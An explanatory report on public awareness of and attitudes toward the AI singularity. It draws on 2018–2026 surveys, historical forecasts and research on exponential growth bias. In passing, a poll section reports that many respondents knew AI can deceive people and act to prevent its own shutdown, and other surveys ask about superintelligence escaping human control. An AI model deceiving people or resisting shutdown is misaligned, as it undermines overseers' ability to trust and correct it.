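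| Risk | Likelihood within ten years | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI tied for last in likelihood and came second to last in impact, just above climate change. The order matters more than the percentages because, taken literally, the answers imply that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that people drifted towards the middle option of 40 to 60 percent. But the order is a poor guide to the real danger. Infectious disease ranked fourth from the bottom in likelihood about eighteen months before the COVID-19 pandemic began.

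The same people did not think advanced AI was far away. The median respondent gave a 54 percent chance that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, would arrive by 2028. Twelve percent thought its effects would be extremely bad, possibly including human extinction, and about another fifth expected them to be bad on balance. Only 26 percent expected them to be good.

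Zhang and Dafoe suggest two ways to reconcile these answers. The average American may not have regarded AI as a substantial global risk, or people may have worried about the long run but expected the harm to come more than ten years later. Zhang and Dafoe also point out that if only high-level machines could cause global harm, the answers would imply about an 80 percent chance of harm once such machines existed. Few people are likely to have believed that and still ranked AI so low. Respondents probably answered each question separately and had never had a reason to connect them.

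Another part of the survey supports this reading. Respondents rated 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage, and considered all of them important. They rated data privacy highest and a failure of critical AI systems lowest, although the description of such a failure included accidents that kill at least 10 percent of humanity. Zhang and Dafoe think people rated this low because it seemed improbable, and note that the media were covering privacy, surveillance and cyber attacks widely at the time.

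Many people knew little about the technology. Zhang and Dafoe cite surveys from 2017 in which nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with AI, and only 9 percent of the British public had heard the term "machine learning". In their own survey, most respondents asked about AI did not think Google Search or Google Translate used it.

### Straight lines and curves

Kurzweil blames what he calls the "intuitive linear" view of the future, in which people assume that change will continue at the pace they have recently experienced. Even experts make this mistake, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks almost straight and people remember the last few years best. He describes a Nobel prizewinner who told a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that the machines needed a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but he expected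 that progress to take only 25 years because the rate was doubling every decade. If the rate doubled steadily every decade, it would take about thirty years, though he also believes that the doubling itself is speeding up.

The early part of such a process is easy to miss. Kurzweil writes that the general public did not notice when the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, but everyone did a decade later, when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said that people readily agree that technological change is accelerating but "don't really incorporate that" into what they expect.

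Experiments show that people underestimate exponential growth, but extending a straight line is sometimes right. A reader discussing *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* pointed to transport, where decades of extremely rapid progress gave way to decades of stagnation. Kurzweil's explanation also fits the 2018 survey badly. If people had been extending a slow trend, they should have put high-level machines many decades away, but they gave about even odds that such machines would arrive within ten years. They may have been guessing, since the survey had only just told them what such machines were. Still, they seem to have had less trouble imagining that the machines would arrive than working out what would follow.

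### Why academics stayed away

Chalmers expected the singularity to interest philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, and found that it mostly didn't. Good was an eminent academic, but few people appreciated his article at the time. The discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute, with some exceptions, such as symposia that Douglas Hofstadter organised at Indiana University in 1999 and Stanford in 2000. Chalmers himself had been interested since he was a student, but he didn't think further about it until he was invited to the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York.

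Chalmers suggests that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" may have put academics off. This can't be the whole explanation for philosophers, who often discuss speculative cases such as brains in vats. They had also spent decades on the related question of whether a machine could really think or be conscious. Chalmers sets much of that debate aside because a system that behaves in a superintelligent way would transform the world whether or not it is conscious. A philosopher could therefore settle the debate about machine minds without addressing the singularity.

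Chalmers called the neglect "a shame". He argued that even a small chance of a singularity was worth some thought, because it could end disease and poverty or destroy humanity. His argument did not depend on a singularity being near. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

### The Singularity Shadow

The futurist David Wood (2022), in *The Singularity Principles*, puts much of the blame on his fellow enthusiasts. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*, a chapter of the book, lists seven of their bad habits:

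- predicting with confidence that AGI will arrive by a particular date;
- being certain that the outcome will be good, or that it will be bad;
- hyping particular methods, people or companies;
- playing down the risks, often in the hope that superintelligence will come soon enough to cure the diseases of old age;
- using the word "singularity" for several different ideas;
- opposing any regulation that might slow progress;
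- neglecting nearer problems, such as climate change, because the singularity will dwarf them.

Wood calls these habits a shadow because they hide the serious idea behind them. Critics notice that an enthusiast is too confident or too vague, and wrongly conclude that the whole subject has the same faults. He thinks even AI professors and heads of AI departments at large companies have been misled this way. He considers it defensible to give a range of dates with probabilities, such as about 10 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2050. But he compares insisting on a narrow range to Bible scholars' prediction that the rapture would come in 1843. He also fears that such dates make people fatalistic when they should be trying to influence how AGI arrives.

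By then, comparing the singularity to religion was an old joke. In *Taking back control of the singularity*, Chace writes under the heading "Rapture for Nerds" that the mere mention of the singularity "raises hackles in some circles". On a London Futurists podcast, Wood denied that it is a religion but conceded that a good outcome would give people almost godlike powers.

Wood's explanation is plausible for people who had encountered the enthusiasts, but less so for everybody else, because someone who had never heard of Kurzweil could not have found him off-putting. Wood gives no data, but researchers could test this with a survey experiment. One group would read a forecast with an exact date and a promise of immortality, and another would read a version with a range of dates and a discussion of the risks instead. If Wood is right, the second group should take the idea more seriously.

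### Fear of extinction

Wood thinks some critics dismiss the singularity because the idea frightens them. Another Transpolitica chapter, *Denying the Singularity*, draws on Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death*, which argued that people build cultures and religions partly to dull their fear of death. Wood applies this to humanity as a whole, arguing that people who can't bear the thought of machines wiping out humanity, or making it unimportant, look for reasons to dismiss the subject. They tell themselves that AI is all hype, that humanity has already survived "singularities" such as writing and the steam engine, or that someone can always pull the plug. Others want to believe that the human mind is too special for a machine to match, perhaps because they hope that the soul survives death. Wood admits that people rarely say this openly, but he thinks it is at the back of some of their minds.

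This theory is very hard to test because critics who say they are afraid confirm it, and those who say they aren't may be in denial. Wood does not measure anyone's fear of death or compare it with their opinion of the singularity.

It is just as easy to find motives for believers. Wood himself says that some enthusiasts play down the risks because they hope superintelligence will arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. The fear of death would then explain both why some people reject the singularity and why others embrace it, so we can't use it to decide who is right. Someone may also find it comforting to think that AI is like any other technology and still have good evidence for it. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the history of electric motors, and anyone who wants to refute them has to address that history.

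### The example of cryonics

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after they die, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Robert Ettinger promoted it in the 1960s in *The Prospect of Immortality*, where he looked forward to a "freezer era". Sixty years later most people know it from science fiction, and only a few thousand take it seriously. An idea that would have enormous consequences if true can therefore be public for decades without catching on, and the singularity could have stayed just as obscure until it happened.

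Cryonics and the singularity both promise an escape from death through technology that doesn't exist yet. But cryonics affects only the people who sign up for it, so everyone else can ignore it, while AI changes the work and schooling of people who never asked for it. The comparison explains how the singularity could remain a minority interest while AI was weak, but it is a poor guide to what happens once people use AI every day.

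### Why indifference was reasonable

All these theories assume that people should have paid attention. But a sensible person in 2010 or 2020 might have looked at the record of earlier forecasts. Chalmers lists several, including one from 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became well known for his warnings about AI. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

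| Forecaster | Year | What they expected | Position at the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | Machines that design better machines, at a guess in 1978 | Failed |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not by 2000 | Failed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | A singularity by 2021 | Failed |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | Open |
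| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 | Open |

Every predicted date that had passed was wrong, though Good had offered his dates as a guess and a probability, and Yudkowsky had withdrawn his long before 2021. The problem was already familiar in 1993, when Vinge mentioned the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years.

The forecasts also sounded like prophecy. They promised immortality and unlimited power, or else the end of the world, usually within the forecaster's lifetime. Predictions of this type have a bad record, so the resemblance is a reasonable warning sign for someone who can't judge the technical argument, even though it has no bearing on whether machines can become superintelligent.

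A layperson couldn't judge whether a singularity was coming. Econlib (2005), an economics website, asked its readers how anyone would know that we were on Kurzweil's path to much higher growth "until we are almost there". US productivity grew by an average of 1.6 percent a year from 1960 to 1992. If that rate doubled every decade, it would reach about 2.3 percent after five years, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary period of good growth. Asking an expert would not have settled the question either. Chalmers, who took the singularity more seriously than most philosophers, wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

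Ignoring all forecasts of upheaval can be sensible. Suppose a person hears twenty in a lifetime, of which one is correct, and cannot tell which. Preparing for each takes 1 unit of effort, and being prepared for the real one avoids a loss equivalent to 10 units. Preparing for all twenty would then take 20 units of effort to avoid a loss of 10, so ignoring them is better. If the avoided loss were 100 units, preparing for all of them would be worthwhile. But anyone predicting upheaval can claim that the stakes are enormous, so people have good reason to discount such claims.

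This defence works much better for the public than for academics and governments. If a specialist could identify the real forecast by using a tenth of a unit to check each one, checking all twenty and preparing for the real one would take 3 units and save 10. Ordinary people could not do this checking themselves, but universities could have done more of it, which was almost all Chalmers was asking for.

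### What the progress since 2022 changed

Forecasters are still as bad at predicting dates as they ever were, and their failed early dates show only that. Progress since 2022 has made the cautious forecasts look worse than the open ones in the table. Chalmers expected no human-level AI before 2040, and Wood thought a 10 percent chance by 2030 was a defensible estimate. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, even people who believed in the singularity expected it too late.

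Good was also much better at predicting what the machine would be like than when it would arrive. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would be good with language and would learn partly from rewards and punishments, which is a fair description of today's leading models. He also thought it might need tiny radio transmitters to connect its artificial neurons, but today's models don't need them.

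The difficulty laypeople face in assessing the idea has changed most. In 2010 they had to choose between experts who disagreed about computers that didn't exist. By December 2026 anyone can give an AI system a problem from their own job and see what it does, and mathematicians have watched such systems solve problems they themselves had failed to solve for decades. People no longer have to rely on enthusiasts for evidence, so the idea's resemblance to prophecy is a much weaker reason to dismiss it.

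Now that people can try a chatbot, it is much harder to defend ignoring superintelligence on the grounds that intelligent machines are imaginary. But trying a chatbot does not show anyone when superintelligence will arrive or what it would do, so it is still reasonable to distrust an exact date and to doubt that anyone can describe life after the singularity.

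## What do people now know, fear and expect?

Nearly all American adults have now heard of AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asks a randomly recruited panel about once a year, "How much have you heard or read about artificial intelligence (AI)?" In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, 15 percent answered "nothing at all". In February 2026, when Pew surveyed 5,119 adults, 3 percent did, and the share who had heard a lot had risen from 26 to 48 percent. Pew dropped a short definition of AI from the question in 2026, but this can't explain much of the change, because the share who had heard nothing had already fallen to 5 percent by June 2025.

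Awareness of AI is still uneven. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026 for its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), and 76 percent had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. Among those who had not used it in the past month, the figure was 53 percent, and 19 percent had heard nothing about it.

People who have heard of AI may not have heard of the singularity. When Pew asked what type of AI first came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots and 8 percent named robots or science fiction. Less than half a percent mentioned AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. None of these polls asked whether people knew the words "superintelligence" or "singularity". Pollsters usually describe superintelligence before asking for opinions about it, so we can't tell from the answers whether people already knew the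 idea.

### What people say they know

Most Americans think they understand AI, but the share varies with the answers a poll offers. In a CBS News (2025) poll of 2,351 adults in March 2025, 67 percent said yes when asked whether they had a good understanding of what AI is. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 70 percent called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable in May 2026, up from 64 percent two years earlier. But when Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked "How much do you feel you know about AI" in March 2026, only 45 percent chose "a great deal" or "a good amount", about the same as a year before. Someone who knows a little can choose "somewhat knowledgeable" in Gallup's survey, but would probably have chosen "just some" in Quinnipiac's.

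Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) tested what 2,000 adults knew about AI's abilities. The firm ran the survey between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents judged whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would gain it within a certain number of years, or never would. Of the respondents, 24 percent got at least 12 right, 61 percent got between 8 and 11, and 15 percent got 7 or fewer. Many knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown.

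Of the people who scored best, 45 percent claimed only a basic understanding. Those who called themselves advanced or expert tended to have opinions like those of the lowest scorers. For example, 46 percent of the self-described experts and 39 percent of the low scorers supported unrestricted development. Surveys that ask people how much they know may therefore be measuring confidence rather than knowledge.

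The test also has weaknesses. The pollster set the correct answers in autumn 2025 and counted running a successful company among the things AI could not do, an answer that can go out of date within a year. The test covered what AI can do now, but understanding the singularity means being able to say what would follow if machines became much more capable.

The share of people who answer "not sure" gives a rough idea of how far they have thought about consequences. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) describes an earlier survey of 1,330 adults, conducted between 17 February and 20 March. Only 9 percent were unsure whether AI would affect the United States positively or negatively over the next ten years, but 17 percent were unsure about its impact on the economy, 26 percent about household utility costs and 30 percent about competition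 with China. Many people therefore had an opinion on AI's overall impact but not on some of its most important parts. In the summer survey, only 8 percent were unsure about privacy, a problem most people have already encountered online.

### What people are worried about

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), the economist Max Roser compares five surveys of US adults, all based on random samples. In every survey, more people were negative than positive, but by very different margins. The table shows four of the surveys.

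| Survey in 2026 | What people judged | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June, 3,488 adults | Whether more AI in daily life makes them concerned or excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, 4–11 May, 3,270 adults | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July, 1,320 adults | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
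| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

In the fifth survey, Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October. Seventeen percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good".

Quinnipiac offered no middle answer. Its negative share is 16 points higher than Gallup's, and its positive share is 25 points higher. The questions differ a little, since Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life, but the comparison suggests that many people who choose a middle answer lean positive when they have to decide. Critics outnumber enthusiasts by more than five to one in Pew's figures, but by only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Roser is right that negative answers are more common under every wording, but a third of Americans expect more good than harm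 in their own lives.

The share of people who fear human extinction varies even more from poll to poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure, 73 percent, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also reports a high one. YouGov asked about technology in general, without naming AI. A poll for the magazine The Argument, described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), asked how likely extinction was.

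| Poll in 2026 | What people were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| The Express Tribune, 16 September | The risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds see at least a moderate risk |
| YouGov, March | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 14% very concerned, 26% somewhat |
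| Jain, 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | The likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% think it likely |

Roser takes the 73 percent to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten human survival. That is fair if "could" includes small chances. Someone who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of extinction may well be very concerned, just as homeowners insure against fires they don't expect. But only about a quarter of voters think AI is likely to kill everyone, and few of them rank AI among their most important issues.

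People also tend to be more afraid of humans misusing AI than of AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac found in September that 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Both groups can want strict rules but may want different ones. A rule that only trusted companies may build powerful AI would be much more reassuring to someone who fears terrorists than to someone who fears the AI itself.

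Job losses are a more common worry. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults and found that 65 percent expected AI to decrease the number of jobs in the United States, while 18 percent expected an increase. Gallup found that 79 percent expected fewer jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025.

People predict trouble for workers in general more readily than for themselves, as Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor quoted by TechSpot, observed. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 7 in 10 thought AI would cut jobs, while 30 percent of employed people feared it would make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier. Annenberg's figure was higher, at 41 percent of employed people, perhaps because it also asked about reduced hours. The general prediction and the personal one can both be right, so the gap isn't necessarily wishful thinking. If AI eliminated one job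 in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be correct, and so would nine in ten of the workers who expected to keep theirs.

Pew also found that people were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In February, 40 percent expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16 percent expected it to be good. For themselves, 31 percent expected a bad effect and 23 percent a good one.

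The fears growing fastest are about people's own surroundings. In a Pew survey of 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October 2026, more people than before expected AI to harm the environment and schools over the next 20 years, and young adults accounted for much of the rise (Park, 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*). Annenberg found that opposition to building new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months.

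### Slower, but towards what?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, however pollsters ask. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC put the share at 64 percent, with 27 percent calling the pace about right and 8 percent too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In a February Pew poll, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, even with a "not sure" option that 16 percent chose. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 6 in 10 registered voters said the same about the use of AI. In YouGov's two May polls (2026), at most 2 percent thought AI was moving too slowly.

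There is less agreement about whether to slow down or stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options later that month, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. But in a November poll of just over 2,000 adults by Blue Rose Research, 58 percent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

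The button may explain the difference. Pressing it requires no sacrifice, stops every country at once and lets people keep the AI they already use, none of which would be true of a real halt. The answers show that many people would prefer AI to stop here, but show little about what they would give up to make that happen.

Blue Rose also asked about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 65 percent of respondents rejected a world without work and 20 percent welcomed it. Sixty-eight percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 72 percent opposed legal rights for AI, and 59 percent did not want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right" as well as AI gone wrong.

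People do want some of what superintelligence might produce. When Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI, 67 percent said that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, and 66 percent said the same of creating abundance. Fifty-eight percent approved of ending disease, ageing and death. Annenberg found that 57 percent expected AI to be good for medical research, by far the most hopeful answer in the 13 areas it covered. People seem to like the cures and the wealth but dislike the loss of work and control that might come with them. They may also hear "a world without work" as a world without wages, and their answers might change if the question said where their income would come from.

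Someone who wanted only the benefits would have a reason to favour AI built for particular purposes, such as finding new drugs. Opinion polls can't show whether such systems could deliver everything people hope for, because that is a technical question.

### When people expect it

For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked Swedes which of six major changes AI would bring, and when. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, of whom 1,026 answered between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each change, such as "a very large increase in unemployment". Those who said yes then chose a period, from less than a year to more than 20 years.

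| What AI will lead to | Expect it at some time | Expect it within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 83% | 57% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 41% | 28% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40% | 20% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 39% | 28% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 34% | 10% |
| Machines that do all jobs as well as humans | 28% | 13% |

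Two-thirds of the Swedes surveyed thought uncontrollable superintelligence would never come, and the most common answer among those who expected it was that it was more than 20 years away. People who rated their knowledge of AI highly tended to expect it slightly later, though the relationship was weak.

In the last two rows, more people expected machines beyond human control than expected machines that could do every job. This is odd because the usual argument is that machines will match human abilities before they escape human control. The answers don't contradict each other outright, since a superintelligence might be unable to fix a roof. Respondents probably judged each scenario separately.

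Fors Connolly and colleagues also grouped the respondents by their patterns of answers. They found that 47 percent were mostly optimistic, 42 percent were ambivalent, and 11 percent doubted that AI would change much. Most of the ambivalent respondents expected medical breakthroughs, but 65 percent of them also expected superintelligence to escape human control, compared with 11 percent of the optimists. People's hopes for medicine are therefore a poor guide to whether they worry about AI.

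Experts generally expect all this sooner, but their answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. When the same survey asked about automating all occupations, which is nearly the same thing, the 50 percent date was 2116. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that the Swedish question resembles the one about occupations, so it may have made respondents more sceptical.

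By spring 2025 the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2031. The AI Futures Project forecast superhuman AI researchers even earlier, in 2027. These forecasters are a small group who chose to specialise in the subject, so they may be unusually inclined to expect rapid change. Still, a majority of Swedes rejected outright what some specialists expected within a few years.

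The Swedes answered in 2024, before much of the recent progress, and some have probably changed their minds. The Americans whom Zhang and Dafoe surveyed in 2018 seemed much less sceptical, but they could give a probability, and their question was about almost all economically relevant tasks instead of all jobs. Someone who thinks the chance is 40 percent could say so in the American survey but would probably answer "will not" in the Swedish one. In Bryson Gillette's survey, about two-thirds of Americans thought companies would eventually develop superhuman AI, but they had just read that several companies were trying to.

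### Outside the United States

Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* ranks the United States among the countries most pessimistic about AI. When Ipsos asked about AI's impact on society today, most Americans called it mixed, 35 percent negative and 10 percent positive. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Ipsos' survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

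The excitement in Asia weakens the argument that anyone who learns about AI will come to fear it. People in different regions may know the same amount about AI but expect different things, perhaps because some have seen new technology bring rapid growth or trust their governments more. The survey measures mood, so it cannot show which explanation is right. An average for Asia also hides differences between countries and reveals little about opinion in China, whose government would have to join any agreement to slow down. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier research, warns against generalising its findings to other parts of the world.

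### How firm are these opinions?

Pollsters expect an answer within seconds, even from people who have never considered the subject. Most people give one out of politeness, making it up from whatever comes to mind, such as a news story, a film or their own job. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed about the October poll, imagined self-driving trucks running day and night on his local motorway. He then mentioned the film *Terminator* and said, "I don't know where it's going to land." A pollster would correctly record him as worried about AI, but the record could not show how much of his worry came from the trucks and how much from the film.

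Annenberg measured how stable such answers are by interviewing the same 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. The correlation between their two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. If each answer combines a lasting opinion with a random element, about 64 percent of the differences between people reflect lasting opinions, and the rest is chance or a real change of mind. The answers were fairly stable, and the correlation was almost the same for how often people had used AI in the past month. The national totals also barely moved, from 42 percent negative to 39 percent. So people do have real opinions about AI, though one person's answer is an unreliable guide to what they will say four months later.

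Some answers are hard to reconcile. Nearly three-quarters of the people in Bryson Gillette's survey supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, so more than a third must have supported both. Some may have wanted a pause first and careful development later, while others probably agreed with anything that sounded cautious.

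Politics also affects what people fear. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If people had only been responding to what AI can do, concern should have risen among conservatives as well. In a September 2026 poll, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

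Good surveys have all these problems, but a poll that a website's readers choose to answer has a worse one, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose that 200 of a site's 1,000 readers are very worried about AI, and that one in ten of them answers the poll but only one in 50 of the others does. The poll receives 20 worried answers and 16 unworried ones, so 56 percent of the answers come from very worried readers, although they make up only 20 percent of the readership. The result would be the same with a million readers if these proportions did not change.

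Roser left opt-in panels out of his comparison for a related reason. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but 3 percent did when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. Self-selected answers can still show what arguments people make and how they express them. YouGov, for example, had an AI interviewer ask more than 1,100 volunteers what they would tell the leaders of AI companies, and stated that the volunteers did not represent the country. Random samples have flaws too, since three-quarters of the Swedes whom Fors Connolly and colleagues invited did not answer.

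### What is left of the old puzzle

Good and Vinge wondered why so few people had noticed what was coming. In the United States, almost everyone has now heard of AI, and most people are worried about it. But the intelligence explosion, the idea that Good thought urgent, has spread much less. When Bryson Gillette told people that many AI researchers think AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in months or even weeks, few of those people thought it would happen quickly.

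People who doubt that there will be a quick step to superintelligence may be right, since researchers disagree about it. But their doubt leaves them little reason to treat superintelligence as more urgent than jobs, schools or electricity bills. Most Americans now expect AI to cause harm, but many don't yet realize how suddenly it could happen.

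## Why are fast and unprecedented changes hard to take in?

People can believe a forecast that AI will soon change almost everything and still carry on as before. Psychologists have studied several habits that could explain this. People misjudge growth that speeds up, treat lucky escapes as proof of safety, stop listening after false alarms, get used to each advance, and wait to see how others react. Most of the evidence comes from other dangers, such as epidemics, storms and smoke in a waiting room, and may not apply to AI. The main exception is an experiment on whether people worry more when experts give an earlier date for AI that can do their jobs.

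### Growth that doubles

Suppose an AI system can do a small share of a company's research, and the share doubles every year until it reaches 100 percent. Seven years before that point it is under 1 percent, and one year before it is only half. The table shows what a manager would conclude by assuming that the share will grow each year by as much as it did the year before.

| Years before the end | Share of the work | Added in the past year | Years left, on a straight line |
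|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.4 points | 254 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 3.1 points | 30 |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5 points | 6 |
| 1 | 50% | 25 points | 2 |

Four years before the end, the manager expects to retire before it happens.

Kurzweil blamed the neglect of the singularity on this mistake, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. In a 1975 experiment, William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to estimate how far a rapidly growing quantity would rise. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 percent of the participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds were below a tenth of it.

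*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) gives a simple formula for these answers. When a quantity grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue the series as if the factor were αe^(βb), where α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. If the quantity doubles at each step and β is 0.2, people continue the series as if it grew by about 15 percent per step (a factor of 2^0.2). After ten steps, the real quantity has grown 1,024-fold and the imagined one 4-fold. Giving people more data points did not improve their guesses, so someone who has watched AI for years may be no better at extending the trend than a newcomer.

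Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 experiment flawed research that scientists cited more and more often to explain the COVID-19 pandemic. But the bias also appears in newer experiments with different designs. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people about an epidemic that starts with 974 cases and spreads for 30 days. Some participants read the daily growth rate, and others read the doubling time. Both groups also estimated how many cases a country would avoid by slowing the spread from a fast rate to a slow one.

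| Question | Description of growth | Median answer | True answer | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with slow growth | 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 | 65% |
| Cases with slow growth | Doubles in 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 | 41% |
| Cases with fast growth | 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 | 90% |
| Cases with fast growth | Doubles in 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 | 67% |
| Cases avoided by slowing down | From 26% to 9% a day | 8,600 | 986,330 | 94% |
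| Cases avoided by slowing down | From 3 to 8 days | 82,000 | 984,271 | 87% |

People did better with doubling times than with daily rates, but they were worst at judging the benefit of slowing the growth. The median person who read daily rates thought slower growth would prevent 8,600 cases, when it would prevent almost a million. Someone who makes this mistake underestimates both the danger and how much slowing the growth would help.

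A calculator can't correct a mistaken idea of how exponential growth works, and people also don't know how wrong they are. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019), participants strongly overestimated how accurate their answers were, even when offered rewards for accuracy.

People underestimate exponential growth even while living through an epidemic. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* describes a study in which 122 people each viewed 20 graphs during the COVID-19 pandemic, when exponential growth was constantly in the news. They still badly underestimated it, especially when a graph had an ordinary scale and showed an epidemic already well advanced. Some did much better with a logarithmic scale, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line.

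### Correcting the mistake

Explaining exponential growth can change which policies people support. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In one, people guessed the total number of US coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses rose almost in a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7 percent. People missed how fast the epidemic was growing, even though they hadn't thought it was small.

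In another experiment, some participants first read three sentences explaining that the number of patients doubled every three days. They judged past growth more accurately than the others and supported social distancing more. In the final experiment, Lammers and colleagues told everyone the current number of infections and the doubling time, and asked them to estimate the number 15 days later. Participants who first estimated the number at four earlier points, three days apart, gave final estimates 173 percent higher than those who answered in one step. They were also more willing to support distancing and a lockdown. In each experiment, if the explanation or the extra estimates had no effect, a difference in support at least this large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

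Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the 15-day experiment with 124 German students in November 2020. The students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and estimated the number on 9 April. Those given a tip to keep doubling, and space to write down the steps, gave estimates 142 percent higher. They also approved more strongly of limits on social contact, but the tip had no clear effect on support for closing restaurants, compulsory masks or teaching partly online. Jäckle and Ettensperger suspect that 10 to 15 percent of the American participants had answered carelessly, which would have raised the average estimate.

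The United States had fewer than 500,000 confirmed cases by 9 April because growth had slowed. If cases had kept doubling every three days, there would have been 1.6 million. A student who guessed 500,000 would have been nearly right, even though the guess showed exponential growth bias.

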